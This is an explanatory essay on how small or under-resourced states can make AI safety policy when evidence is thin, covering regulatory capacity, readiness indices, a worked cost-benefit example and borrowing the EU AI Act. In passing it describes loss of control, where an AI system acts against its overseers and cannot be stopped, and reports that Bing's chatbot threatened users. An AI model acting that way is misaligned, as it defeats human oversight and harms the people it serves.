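# How low-capacity states can set AI safety policy when evidence is thin

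## Which states this concerns and what they have to decide

AI safety policy consists of the laws, purchasing conditions, tests and official decisions that governments use to try to keep AI from causing serious harm. The best-known examples come from the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, which have large regulators, leading AI companies or both, but most governments have neither. A low-capacity state has too few skilled staff, too little money or too little bargaining power to write, check and enforce technical rules alone. It still has to make AI policy, usually with little evidence about what AI has done to people within its borders.

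Suppose a foreign company offers an AI system to a social affairs ministry with three technical staff. The system would read applications for a disability benefit, decide who qualifies and answer applicants' questions in a chat window. The country has no AI law, the company has not tested the system in the main local language, and the minister wants an answer before the budget closes.

The case is invented, but its elements are common. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a small state buying a national identity system may find only two credible vendors. The contract, he adds, is negligible to a global supplier. He says data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. This is a practitioner's estimate, and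 he cites no survey to support it.

An offer like this one involves several organisations. A model is the trained program that turns an input (here an application form) into an output (a decision or a reply). A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies build other products on top of it. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The organisation that uses the finished system is the deployer, in this case the ministry. The vendor may be a third company that rents the model from its developer, so the system's behaviour can change without the ministry or even the vendor deciding to change it. Shareef wants buyers to demand advance notice of any model change that alters who qualifies for a service.

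### The four parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is the ability to write a rule, inspect what it covers, enforce it and bargain with those it binds. For the ministry, writing a rule means stating what the system must and must not do in terms a court could apply. Inspecting requires someone who can tell whether the system's refusals are correct. Enforcing means withholding payment, imposing a fine or switching the system off, and having that decision upheld on appeal. The company won't accept any of these conditions unless the ministry has some bargaining power.

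A government can have one of these and lack another. Egypt, for example, is strong on paper. The Government AI Readiness Index, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compile for the consultancy Oxford Insights, includes a "policy capacity" score that covers a government's AI policy vision, the resources behind it and its international cooperation. Egypt scored a perfect 100 on policy capacity, level with the United Kingdom and Australia, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Its overall score was 57.5, which put it 51st in the world. Nigeria came 35th on policy capacity and 70th overall.

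Even rich jurisdictions can write AI rules faster than they can staff the bodies that enforce them. Deasey-Weinstein points out in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the EU set aside roughly a billion euros to implement and enforce its AI Act, yet many member states missed the deadline for appointing authorities, and only 8 of 27 had named a single point of contact. In May 2026 the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

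Deasey-Weinstein leads AI work for the national digital strategy of the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people. The islands have a small civil service and no AI regulator. They do have a financial regulator that already uses risk-based supervision for a finance industry of global size, and an ombudsman's office experienced in cross-border compliance. The plan is to teach both bodies about AI. A government that could not draft an AI act may therefore still be able to inspect and penalise a bank that uses AI.

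A state's bargaining power with technology companies depends mostly on the size of its market, which hiring more inspectors would not change. Companies may have reason to cooperate with governments of large markets, but they have less need of good relations with small ones, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

### Small, poor, developing, or without an AI developer

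Writers on this subject often treat these four descriptions as one. They pick out different states, and the shortages differ too.

New Zealand is small and rich. It ranks 38th in the readiness index, although until 2025 it was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, without an AI strategy. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) places it in the Global South alongside Fiji and the Caribbean states, but the World Bank classes it as high-income. A university there released its own reasoning model in 2025, and Microsoft has pledged to invest up to $8 billion there over four years. India has far more influence than either country, despite its much lower incomes. Its government is putting almost $1.3 billion into AI infrastructure over five years and has acquired 38,000 specialised AI chips, and few companies would walk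 away from its market.

Having a domestic AI developer is a poor guide to a state's other capacities. Libya got its first home-made generative model, LibiGPT, in October 2025, but that doesn't show whether Libyan officials could examine a foreign system that a hospital wanted to buy. Most states have no domestic developer, including many that regulate medicines and aircraft competently. UNCTAD (2025), a policy brief, separates the skills needed to adopt AI, measured by the share of working-age people with higher education, from the skills needed to develop it, measured by the share who write code on GitHub. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, score low on both.

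The hardest cases are states that face several shortages at once, such as Nauru or Tuvalu, or a poor country with a larger population and a two-person technology unit. Cai and Guan observe that many such governments depend heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional organisations.

### What AI safety rules cover

The harms fall roughly into four groups. The first is misuse, as when a criminal clones the voice of a victim's relative to extract money, or uses a model to break into a bank. The second is malfunction, when a system fails while people are using it as intended, as when a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Such failures can spread across countries. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which did not involve AI, crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world, and UNCTAD cites it as an example of the risk of relying on a few suppliers.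 The third is loss of control, when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The fourth is harm in public services, for which the ministry itself is responsible. A wrongful refusal of a disability benefit can ruin someone even if no criminal is involved and the software reports no error.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by a mainly Beijing-based writing group, finds that cyberattacks, fraud and false content are already causing substantial harm, and that harm from AI in critical systems is increasing. The evidence for loss of control and other catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary assessment in July 2026. Hardly any of this evidence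 comes from low-capacity states.

A government can act on these harms at four points.

A state can require developers to test their models before release. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can cause or assist harm and whether its safeguards hold. Some governments have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises on them, usually without enforcement powers. Britain's had evaluated more than 30 leading systems by December 2025. Developers are best placed to deal with loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse, because only they can change how a model is trained. But a state with no developer at home has less influence over developers than over anyone else it might regulate. Developers also have less influence over an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

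Deployers are much easier to reach, because banks, hospitals and ministries have local addresses and often local licences that a regulator can suspend. A rule for deployers can require a human reviewer with real authority to overturn an automated refusal, and a regulator can enforce it without knowing how the model works. Such a rule does nothing about a foreign fraudster using the same model.

When the state buys AI, it can write conditions into the contract without passing a new law. Shareef has drafted five such conditions, including logs that nobody can alter undetected and a statement of where the training data came from. He cautions that contracts this small give regulators little leverage. Rich countries find buying AI hard too. In the OECD's comparison, 30 of 36 members have at least one body governing AI in the public sector, but their readiness to procure AI lags behind their funding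 of it.

Finally, a state with large data centres on its soil can demand to know who is training what in them, and can in principle cut off the power. Few states host enough computing to do this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that by 2025 China had 85 state-backed computing clusters large enough to train advanced models, and Europe and Central Asia had 44. Latin America and the Caribbean had eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. Most large clusters are private, so the count understates the total. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres of all kinds in Africa at about 260, under 6 per cent of the American figure. Hosting can also make a state dependent in a new way. Companies in the Emirates, for example, needed the US Commerce Department's approval to import Nvidia's best chips.

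### What the counts show

Three sorts of figure turn up again and again in this debate, and each measures something narrower than capacity.

Participation is the most quoted measure. UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven international AI governance initiatives. A UN advisory body made the count in 2024, and the seven were the OECD and G20 principles, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the Council of Europe's treaty. The count predates the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, and the agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai the same month. It also doesn't measure influence, since a government can sign a declaration without having anyone to send to the working group.

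National AI strategies have spread quickly. UNCTAD found that 89 countries had one at the end of 2023, including about two thirds of developed countries but only six of the least developed, or roughly one in eight. According to Stanford HAI, more than half of new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. By the end of 2025, Iida and colleagues counted 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with a strategy in place or in preparation, while most small Pacific islands still had none and Fiji was aiming for 2027. Stanford HAI warns that these data cover what governments intend, not whether they carried it out. A strategy is also mostly a plan for promoting AI and may contain no safety rules.

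Readiness indices look more like a measure of capacity. Iida and colleagues score 195 governments on 69 indicators to assess how far each can harness AI to benefit the public, and safety is one part of that. In the January 2026 version, sub-Saharan Africa averages 29.12 out of 100 and the Pacific 31.05. The Pacific average includes Australia at 73.11 and New Zealand at 61.23. Fiji is third in the region at 37.26, and the other islands all rank below 130th in the world.

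AI readiness scores call for caution, especially for small states. A country can move up the ranking by publishing a document. Jamaica is the only member of the Caribbean Community in the top 100, and Oxford Insights attributes this to Jamaica's newly published strategy, according to Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Ranked 154th Globally in AI Readiness Across CARICOM*. Data are also missing where capacity is lowest. UCLA's *Data Critique*, a project on an earlier edition of the index, lists Dominica, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu among the countries the compilers dropped for having data on fewer than half the indicators. The compilers filled most other gaps with the average of similar countries, so some small states' scores were based partly on other countries' data.

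The World Internet Conference's study is more relevant because it assesses how well prepared countries are for the risks of advanced AI in particular. It checked 24 countries against 130 yes-or-no facts, using public documents up to 31 August 2026, and graded each country from S (best) to D on 22 indicators. Countries did best on institutions. About two thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting AI standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. The share fell below 40 per cent for adversarial testing of AI systems, to about a quarter for reporting incidents and to about a fifth for controlling how systems are deployed. This fits the pattern in Egypt, where writing rules is well ahead of inspecting and enforcing, even though 13 of the 24 countries in this sample are rich.

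The high-income countries were well ahead, and the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well overall as the combined group below them. The second finding is weak because that lower group has only three countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and none of them is small. The researchers chose countries partly for how much information those countries publish, and they caution against extending the results to countries outside the sample. Their method also has a bias that matters for places like the Cayman Islands, because it gives no credit for a general data protection or cybersecurity law unless the law mentions AI. A government that sensibly extends its existing laws to cover AI therefore looks less prepared than one that passes an AI act and never implements it.

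Nobody has measured how well the weakest states could govern AI, but the available figures support the narrower conclusion that the shortage of people who can test, monitor and respond is more severe than the shortage of policy texts.

### The choices

The ministry and the government behind it have seven broad options, which they can combine.

- They can write a rule of their own. This fits local needs best and draws on all four parts of capacity.
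- They can copy another jurisdiction's law, which saves most of the drafting. The inspectors do not come with it.
- They can shelter under foreign rules, on the bet that a developer who obeys Brussels or California will sell the same safeguarded product everywhere. This costs nothing, and gives them no say when the foreign rule changes.
- They can rely on tests that somebody else has run, such as those of a foreign safety institute, and keep the decision at home. The doubtful step is whether a result obtained in English, on other people's cases, holds for their own applicants.
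- They can share the work with neighbours, through joint experts, joint tests or joint purchasing. Shareef thinks this the only realistic path for island states, none of which he expects ever to audit an advanced model alone.
- They can refuse, either by turning down the system or by declining to adopt a rule that others are urging on them. Refusing a system is within reach of the weakest government, but it can be costly. Shareef's example is a minister who must choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early warning at all.
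- They can wait for better evidence. In the meantime banks, hospitals and ministries go on signing contracts, and once citizens' data sit in a foreign cloud it may be impossible to move them without breaking the service.

The three officials considering the benefit system cannot postpone the contract by waiting for a law. They have to give the company an answer before anyone knows how often the system wrongly refuses people in their country.

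## When thin evidence justifies acting and when it justifies waiting

Whether the three officials should wait or impose conditions on the benefit system depends on which evidence they lack. Evidence is thin when it is too weak to settle how large a harm is, whether a rule reduces it, or whether foreign findings apply locally. Writers on AI policy often treat these gaps as a single "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose models, describes the dilemma as a choice between acting on limited evidence, which can produce useless or harmful policies, and waiting for more, which can leave people exposed. This description is accurate but doesn't help officials choose, because the sensible response depends on which gap they face.

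### Which evidence is missing

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the widest recent survey of the gaps in the evidence. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, has 40 members, including scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis as well as from the countries that build the leading models. It will publish its first full assessment in 2027.

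The size of a harm is often unknown because nobody measures it, or because those who do keep the results private. The UN panel could not say how much AI has raised the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or what its overall effect on jobs will be. It found that developers largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share.

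Figures for poorer countries are even less reliable. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that such states should invest in AI safety early because they have fewer resources to absorb a shock. Their best example is a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP. They fear that AI will make such attacks more frequent. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion. These figures cannot both be right, because Africa's combined GDP was roughly $2.7 trillion, and $4.12 billion is about 0.15 per cent of that.

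Counting mistakes closes this gap, and it doesn't always take AI experts. The ministry could pick 300 of the system's refusals at random and have experienced caseworkers decide them again. If the caseworkers find no mistakes, very probably fewer than 1 per cent of all the system's refusals are wrong. If they find ten, the share is probably between about 2 and 6 per cent.

Even if the ministry knew the rate of wrongful refusals, it would not know whether a rule can reduce it. A human reviewer might catch the mistakes, or might approve whatever the screen shows. To find out, the ministry has to try the rule somewhere, for instance by placing reviewers in half of its district offices for six months and rechecking a sample of refusals from both halves. It can't look the answer up, because existing instruments are rarely evaluated this way. The UN panel identified more than 40 types of instrument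 for governing AI, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include measures of real-world effectiveness. Some include no measures, and others cover only inputs. The European Union lacks this evidence as much as a small island state does.

The third gap is that findings that are sound in one place may not hold elsewhere. According to the panel, evidence on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and the economic studies lean towards large firms and formal work. Results differ even between rich countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. More American studies would not help a third country learn which of the two it resembles. Its officials need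 to ask what the foreign result depended on and check that one thing at home. For the benefit system, that might be the language people apply in, or whether refused applicants ever appeal.

UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the panel's work. That was his political judgement. The panel's mandate is to describe the evidence without prescribing policy, and the weaknesses it describes can support either acting or waiting.

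### The case for a high evidential bar

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" usually come from people who want strong evidence before a government adopts demanding rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the main ones and then argues against them. California Governor Gavin Newsom said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kinds of regulation until people understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there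 are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

For a low-capacity state, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. A mistaken rule does damage. It may keep a useful system out of the country, or load costs onto hospitals and benefit nobody.
2. Rules are hard to repeal once companies have paid to comply and officials have built jobs around them.
3. Every rule takes staff, and the same few people could be working on something else.
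4. Better evidence will arrive in the meantime.

If all four hold, a government does better to wait until the evidence is strong.

The premise about staff is the strongest one for a low-capacity state, and it is mostly missing from the American debate. If a three-person unit spends half a year enforcing a rule against a harm that turns out not to exist, it loses half a year of work on other problems, such as bank fraud. Whether the premise about repeal holds depends on the rule's legal form. A condition in a purchasing contract ends with the contract, whereas an act of parliament stays in force until parliament finds time to repeal it. The harm done by a mistaken rule also varies. A needless duty to report accidents wastes some hours, but a needless ban on automated benefit decisions could leave applicants waiting for months.

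The last premise is often false. If nobody in the country records wrongful refusals, another year of waiting will produce another year without records.

### The case against it

Casper and colleagues begin with the people who produce the evidence. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers prefer effects they can measure in a laboratory, so subtler social harms get less attention. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. AI researchers are mostly English-speaking and come from a handful of countries, so subjects like caste discrimination in India get little study. A high bar for evidence therefore favors harms that are easy to measure and that occur where the researchers live. The UN panel's findings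 about the geography of the evidence support this point, which is the one that matters most to low-capacity states.

*Pitfalls* supports its argument partly with the history of two industries that asked for more evidence when they already had plenty. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964. Yet a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The compulsory warning introduced the next year was a single line on the packet. Tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger although their own research confirmed the harm, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study that Newsom commissioned after the veto. In the fossil-fuel industry, a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned in 1968 of melting ice caps and rising seas, and Exxon's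 scientists later modelled the warming with considerable accuracy. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer still called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

These precedents prove less than they seem to. By 1965 the evidence on smoking was strong and the industry was misrepresenting it, whereas the evidence for the worst AI risks really is thin. Both cases are also early warnings that turned out to be right, and a fair test would include false alarms. The California study cautions against assuming that AI companies share the motives of oil and tobacco companies. But the precedents do support the narrower claim that the companies held the best evidence and withheld it, so a government that simply waited would not have received it.

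There is now some evidence on whether AI companies supply the evidence they ask for. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and consultations about AI. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from trade associations, which mostly speak for the same businesses, 1.7 times as many. Citation counts don't measure the quality of the sources, and companies also lobby in private, so the study can't show that they argue in bad faith. But it does suggest that a small regulator should ask everyone who responds to a consultation for sources, especially companies.

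*Pitfalls* distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that a government with thin evidence should pass process rules first, because registers, risk assessments and accident reports are how it comes to understand the risks.

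This concession narrows the dispute considerably. The California study recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but it also favours disclosure, outside testing and the reporting of harms. The remaining dispute is whether process rules impose little burden and produce evidence. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is surely true for a company worth billions but not for a ministry whose three technical staff would have to read what comes in. If nobody reads a risk assessment, it produces no evidence. Nor has anyone shown how well process rules work in practice, since the UN panel's finding about unmeasured instruments applies to them too.

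### What a tiny regulator could collect

Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, most of them duties for developers of the most advanced systems. By their count, the EU had fully met nine by February 2025 and Britain only one, the founding of its institute. A regulator with the one to five technical staff that Shareef describes could pursue several of these goals if it applied them to deployers. The sorting below is a judgement about what each goal would demand of such a regulator.

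| What a tiny regulator could do | Goals |
|---|---|
| Carry them out itself, aimed at local deployers | Incident reporting; registration; monitoring after deployment; shutdown procedures; whistleblower protection |
| Ask for copies of existing documents, with little ability to check them | Basic information about the model; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; security measures; access to all this documentation |
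| Put them into law, and enforce them rarely | Labels on AI-generated content; letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Leave them to others | A national AI institute; records of developers' computing power |

Registration would mean a spreadsheet listing every system that makes or recommends decisions about citizens, its vendor and the official responsible for it. Incident reporting needs a form, a deadline and someone to read the reports. For shutdown, the regulator would ask each deployer to write a plan for returning to paper and to demonstrate it once. Protecting whistleblowers takes little technical skill, but in a small country colleagues can often guess who spoke up, so an ombudsman outside the ministry should probably handle complaints.

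Incident reports are also easy to misread. A hospital that reports 12 errors may be safer than one that reports none. In the first years of reporting, a rising count may only mean that more people have learned how to report, so the regulator can't treat it as a measure of the amount of harm.

### An invented example

A calculation with an invented case and invented numbers makes it easier to see when waiting is the better choice. A government suspects that automated benefit decisions are harming people and puts the chance that the harm is real at 20 per cent. If it is real, it costs 50 million a year. A rule requiring human review would cut the harm by 40 per cent and cost 3 million a year to run. Repealing the rule would cost 2 million. The government looks two years ahead and ignores interest.

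The rule costs 3 million a year. It prevents 20 million of damage a year if the harm is real, for a net gain of 17 million, and prevents nothing if it is not. With a 0.2 probability that the harm is real, the expected gain is 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would end with this figure and support the rule.

But the government may learn something. Suppose first that it will learn the truth after one year whatever it does, perhaps because a larger country runs the same system and will publish an audit.

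- If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second it adopts the rule only if the harm is real, which is worth 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 million.
- If it acts now, it expects to gain 1 million in the first year. In the second it keeps the rule if the harm is real (worth 3.4 million) and otherwise repeals it, since paying 2 million once beats wasting another 3. The expected cost of repeal is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 million. The total is 1 + 3.4 − 1.6 = 2.8 million.
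- If it acts now with a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed, an unneeded rule lapses for free. The total is 1 + 3.4 = 4.4 million.

Now suppose that only the rule produces evidence, because nobody but the reviewers will examine the decisions. A government that waits knows no more in the second year than in the first, so the best it can do is adopt the rule on the same odds, which is worth 1 million. The other two figures don't change.

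| Value over two years, in millions | Truth comes out regardless | Only the rule produces evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then decide | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Act now, repeal if unneeded | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Act now with a free sunset clause | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Economists call the advantage of waiting in the first column quasi-option value, the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through the standard example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. If the government waits, it can still clear the forest later, but if it clears the forest now, it can never find out that the trees were worth more. The chapter also notes that waiting has no such value if it will not produce the missing information. That is the second column of the table, and it is the more likely case in a state where nobody keeps records.

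In the example, the irreversible part of acting is the 2 million cost of repeal. If repeal cost less than 1.25 million, acting at once would be better than waiting, even if the government would learn the truth without acting. The government should also act now, even without a sunset clause, if the probability is above about 23 per cent.

A sunset clause is so valuable here because a permanent rule would need repeal 80 per cent of the time, while a rule with the clause would need renewal only 20 per cent of the time. Even if renewal also cost 2 million, the clause would still be worth 4 million, more than waiting. A busy parliament may let a useful rule lapse, but with these numbers the clause is better than a permanent rule unless parliament would fail to renew a needed rule almost half the time. Companies may also put off complying with a rule they expect to disappear. And if nobody collects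 evidence before the rule expires, parliament will know no more when it votes on renewal than it did at the start.

The same calculation applies to a cheap process rule. Suppose a reporting duty cost half a million, ran for one year and revealed the truth without reducing the harm. It would be worth 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9 million, slightly more than the full rule without a sunset clause. So Casper and colleagues are right in this case, but only if the reports reveal the truth, which requires people to read them.

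The ministry can get the effect of a sunset clause by signing a one-year contract that requires human review of refusals and ends unless the ministry renews it.

### When the harm cannot be undone

In the cases so far, the damage stopped as soon as the rule began, but some harms last longer. A leaked identity database stays leaked, and people who lose their homes after a wrongful refusal may not recover them when the ministry corrects the error. The early internet is a larger example, built for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a runaway program infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day, yet according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the network's security weaknesses had become locked in by the time it was commercial.

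Suppose that, in the example, an unchecked first year also causes lasting damage, and that the rule would cut this damage by 40 per cent too. Waiting was better than acting by 0.6 million. Lasting damage of 7.5 million would cancel that advantage, since 0.2 × 0.4 × 7.5 = 0.6. So the government should act rather than wait if the lasting damage exceeds 15 per cent of one year's cost.

Irreversibility can also favour waiting, because a country cannot recover money it has sunk into a policy. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models policies with sunk costs alongside permanent damage. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the sunk costs and political inflexibility of policies often outweigh the permanence of the damage. Both papers are about the environment, where the sunk costs can be power stations and factories.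 A condition in a software contract has much lower sunk costs, so the case for acting is probably stronger for AI rules of that sort. An expensive national licensing system would have sunk costs more like those of power stations.

The prospect of better science justifies starting early only under certain conditions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two economies that face the same risk from a substance whose harm builds up with use, only one of which expects scientific news. That economy has a reason to hold back on prevention, since it can adjust its efforts once it knows more, but also a reason to start now, since holding back leaves it more exposed when the news arrives. It should start earlier than the other economy only if people's prudence, which measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier, is more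 than twice their risk aversion. For the utility function that economists use most, this requires a relative risk aversion below 1. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

Whether to act or wait also depends on how fast people learn. In *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a technical text with a chapter on climate, waiting can be the best policy when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a nearby tipping point favour early action. In a low-capacity state, local learning about AI is slow but adoption is fast, which points towards acting early on harms that are hard to undo.

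### When nobody knows the probability

All these results depend on the 20 per cent, and for many AI harms nobody could defend such a number. In those cases, people appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This claim is modest, because it removes one excuse for delay but still requires the measure to be worth its cost. Stronger versions require regulators to ban or control any activity that might cause significant harm until someone shows that it is safe.

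One way to make the strong version precise is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the example, if the harm is real, doing nothing for two years costs 100 million, waiting a year and then acting costs 83 million, and acting now costs 66 million. If the harm isn't real, acting now costs 5 million and the other options cost nothing. The worst case for every option is that the harm is real, so this method leads to adopting the rule now.

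The strong principle would still require the rule if the chance of harm were one in a million, or if the rule cost 19 million a year. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, calls the principle conceptually unsound for reasons of this kind and says it would lower welfare, though regulators should still take account of society's particular dislike of very large harms. Refusing or banning a system has worst cases too. The minister in Shareef's example who refuses the secret cyclone model risks a cyclone without a warning, and a ban on the benefit system may leave disabled people waiting for money. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also warn that politicians can use the principle for demagogy or protectionism, which here might mean a "safety" rule written to favour a minister's preferred local vendor.

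Officials don't need to know the exact probability, only whether it is above the level at which acting is better than waiting, which they can calculate from the same figures. In the example, that level is 23 per cent without a sunset clause and 15 per cent with one, if evidence will emerge even without the rule. If only the rule produces evidence, the levels fall to 13 and 8 per cent respectively. People who can't agree on a probability can often agree on whether it is above or below 15 per cent. If they can't agree even on that, the decision is close, and the case for a small trial with an end date is stronger.

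This method gives a small state little reason to regulate locally against the most frightening risks. Loss of control over an advanced model could cost more than any figure in the example. But for a state with no developer and few data centres, the 40 per cent would fall to almost zero, because nothing it could require of its own banks and hospitals would make such an event noticeably less likely. A rule that reduces a harm by almost nothing is worth almost nothing, however large the harm is. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, reach a related conclusion about global pollution, where they do not expect precautionary policies to emerge. A small state's best use of a precautionary argument about catastrophic AI is probably in negotiations with the countries where the developers are, while its own officials spend their time on harms that a local rule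 can reduce.

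## Copying another country's AI law

Once a government decides that a local rule is worthwhile, the quickest way to get one is to copy another country's. Regulatory borrowing means enacting a rule modelled on another jurisdiction's law, and lawyers call the result a legal transplant. The practice is old. Much of Latin America based its civil codes on French and Spanish ones, and most former British colonies kept English common law after independence. For AI, the usual model is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans a few uses and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems but few on the rest.

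Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four ways EU rules spread, all of which are often called the Brussels Effect. EU law applies directly to some foreign companies because their actions have effects inside the EU. Other companies choose to follow EU rules in every country they serve. European ideas also enter treaties and technical standards. Finally, foreign parliaments write laws that resemble the EU's, and Greenleaf's example is Chile. Borrowing here means only this last process, which leaves the state with its own law to enforce.

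### Text, goals and institutions

The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and override its decisions. If the government considering the benefit system wants the same protection, it could copy the article word for word. It could copy only the goal and write its own rule, for instance that no refusal takes effect until a named caseworker has signed it. Or it could copy the institutions by hiring inspectors who can read the vendor's technical files and setting up a tribunal to hear the vendor's appeal. Copying the text takes a lawyer a few weeks, but the inspectors need salaries every year.

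Few parliaments copy even the text of a foreign law in full, so people can disagree about whether a law is a copy. The law firm Bowmans calls Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 "loosely modelled" on the AI Act, while TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes it as borrowing heavily. Both descriptions are fair, because the drafters adopted the Act's four levels of risk and many of its duties for high-risk systems but left out its detailed definitions and its rules for general-purpose models.

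### Why governments copy

Copying a law saves drafting work. The EU institutions took about three years to get from the Commission's proposal to the final AI Act, and a three-person unit cannot repeat that work. A borrowed text also comes with official guidance, legal commentaries and eventually court judgments, which local officials can read for free.

Governments also hope for better access to a large market. The best evidence comes from data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018, the European Commission issues an adequacy decision if it finds a country's data law "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and personal data can then flow there freely. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), cites a study which found that such decisions raised digital trade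 by up to 14 per cent. ITIF is a Washington think tank that campaigns against EU-style rules with its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF's published list of supporters has included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are bound by those rules.

Few of the states that copied the GDPR have received an adequacy decision from the European Commission. ITIF counted 16 such decisions in 2025, only two of them for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all passed similar laws without receiving one, although the Commission published a draft decision for Brazil that September. Small size does not seem to be the obstacle, since Andorra, Jersey and the Faroe Islands all have decisions. Genga (2026) notes in *AI-enhanced cross-border data flows and economic sovereignty in Kenya and South Africa* that supporters of alignment with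 EU data law still expect it to bring African states market access and investor confidence.

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, which recognise other countries' data protection laws. A Kenyan company that wants to sell recruitment software in Germany must comply with the Act whether or not Kenya has copied it. The EU can sign agreements that let foreign auditors certify systems for its market, but the auditors must be competent, and copying the Act doesn't train them. Exporters may still want their country to copy it. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that comply with EU rules to export will lobby for the same rules at home, so that their domestic competitors carry the same costs. That would help the exporters, but it is a poor reason to impose the rules on a clinic with no European customers.

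Foreign help and prestige also encourage states to copy laws. The EU supported the drafting of Kenya's data protection law and later held it up as a model. ITIF describes this as pressure, but help with drafting is much weaker pressure than a condition attached to aid. Prestige requires no spending by a donor. Investors and index compilers can see a new law the day it passes, but nobody can tell for years whether anyone enforces it.

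### Two explanations of why copies fail

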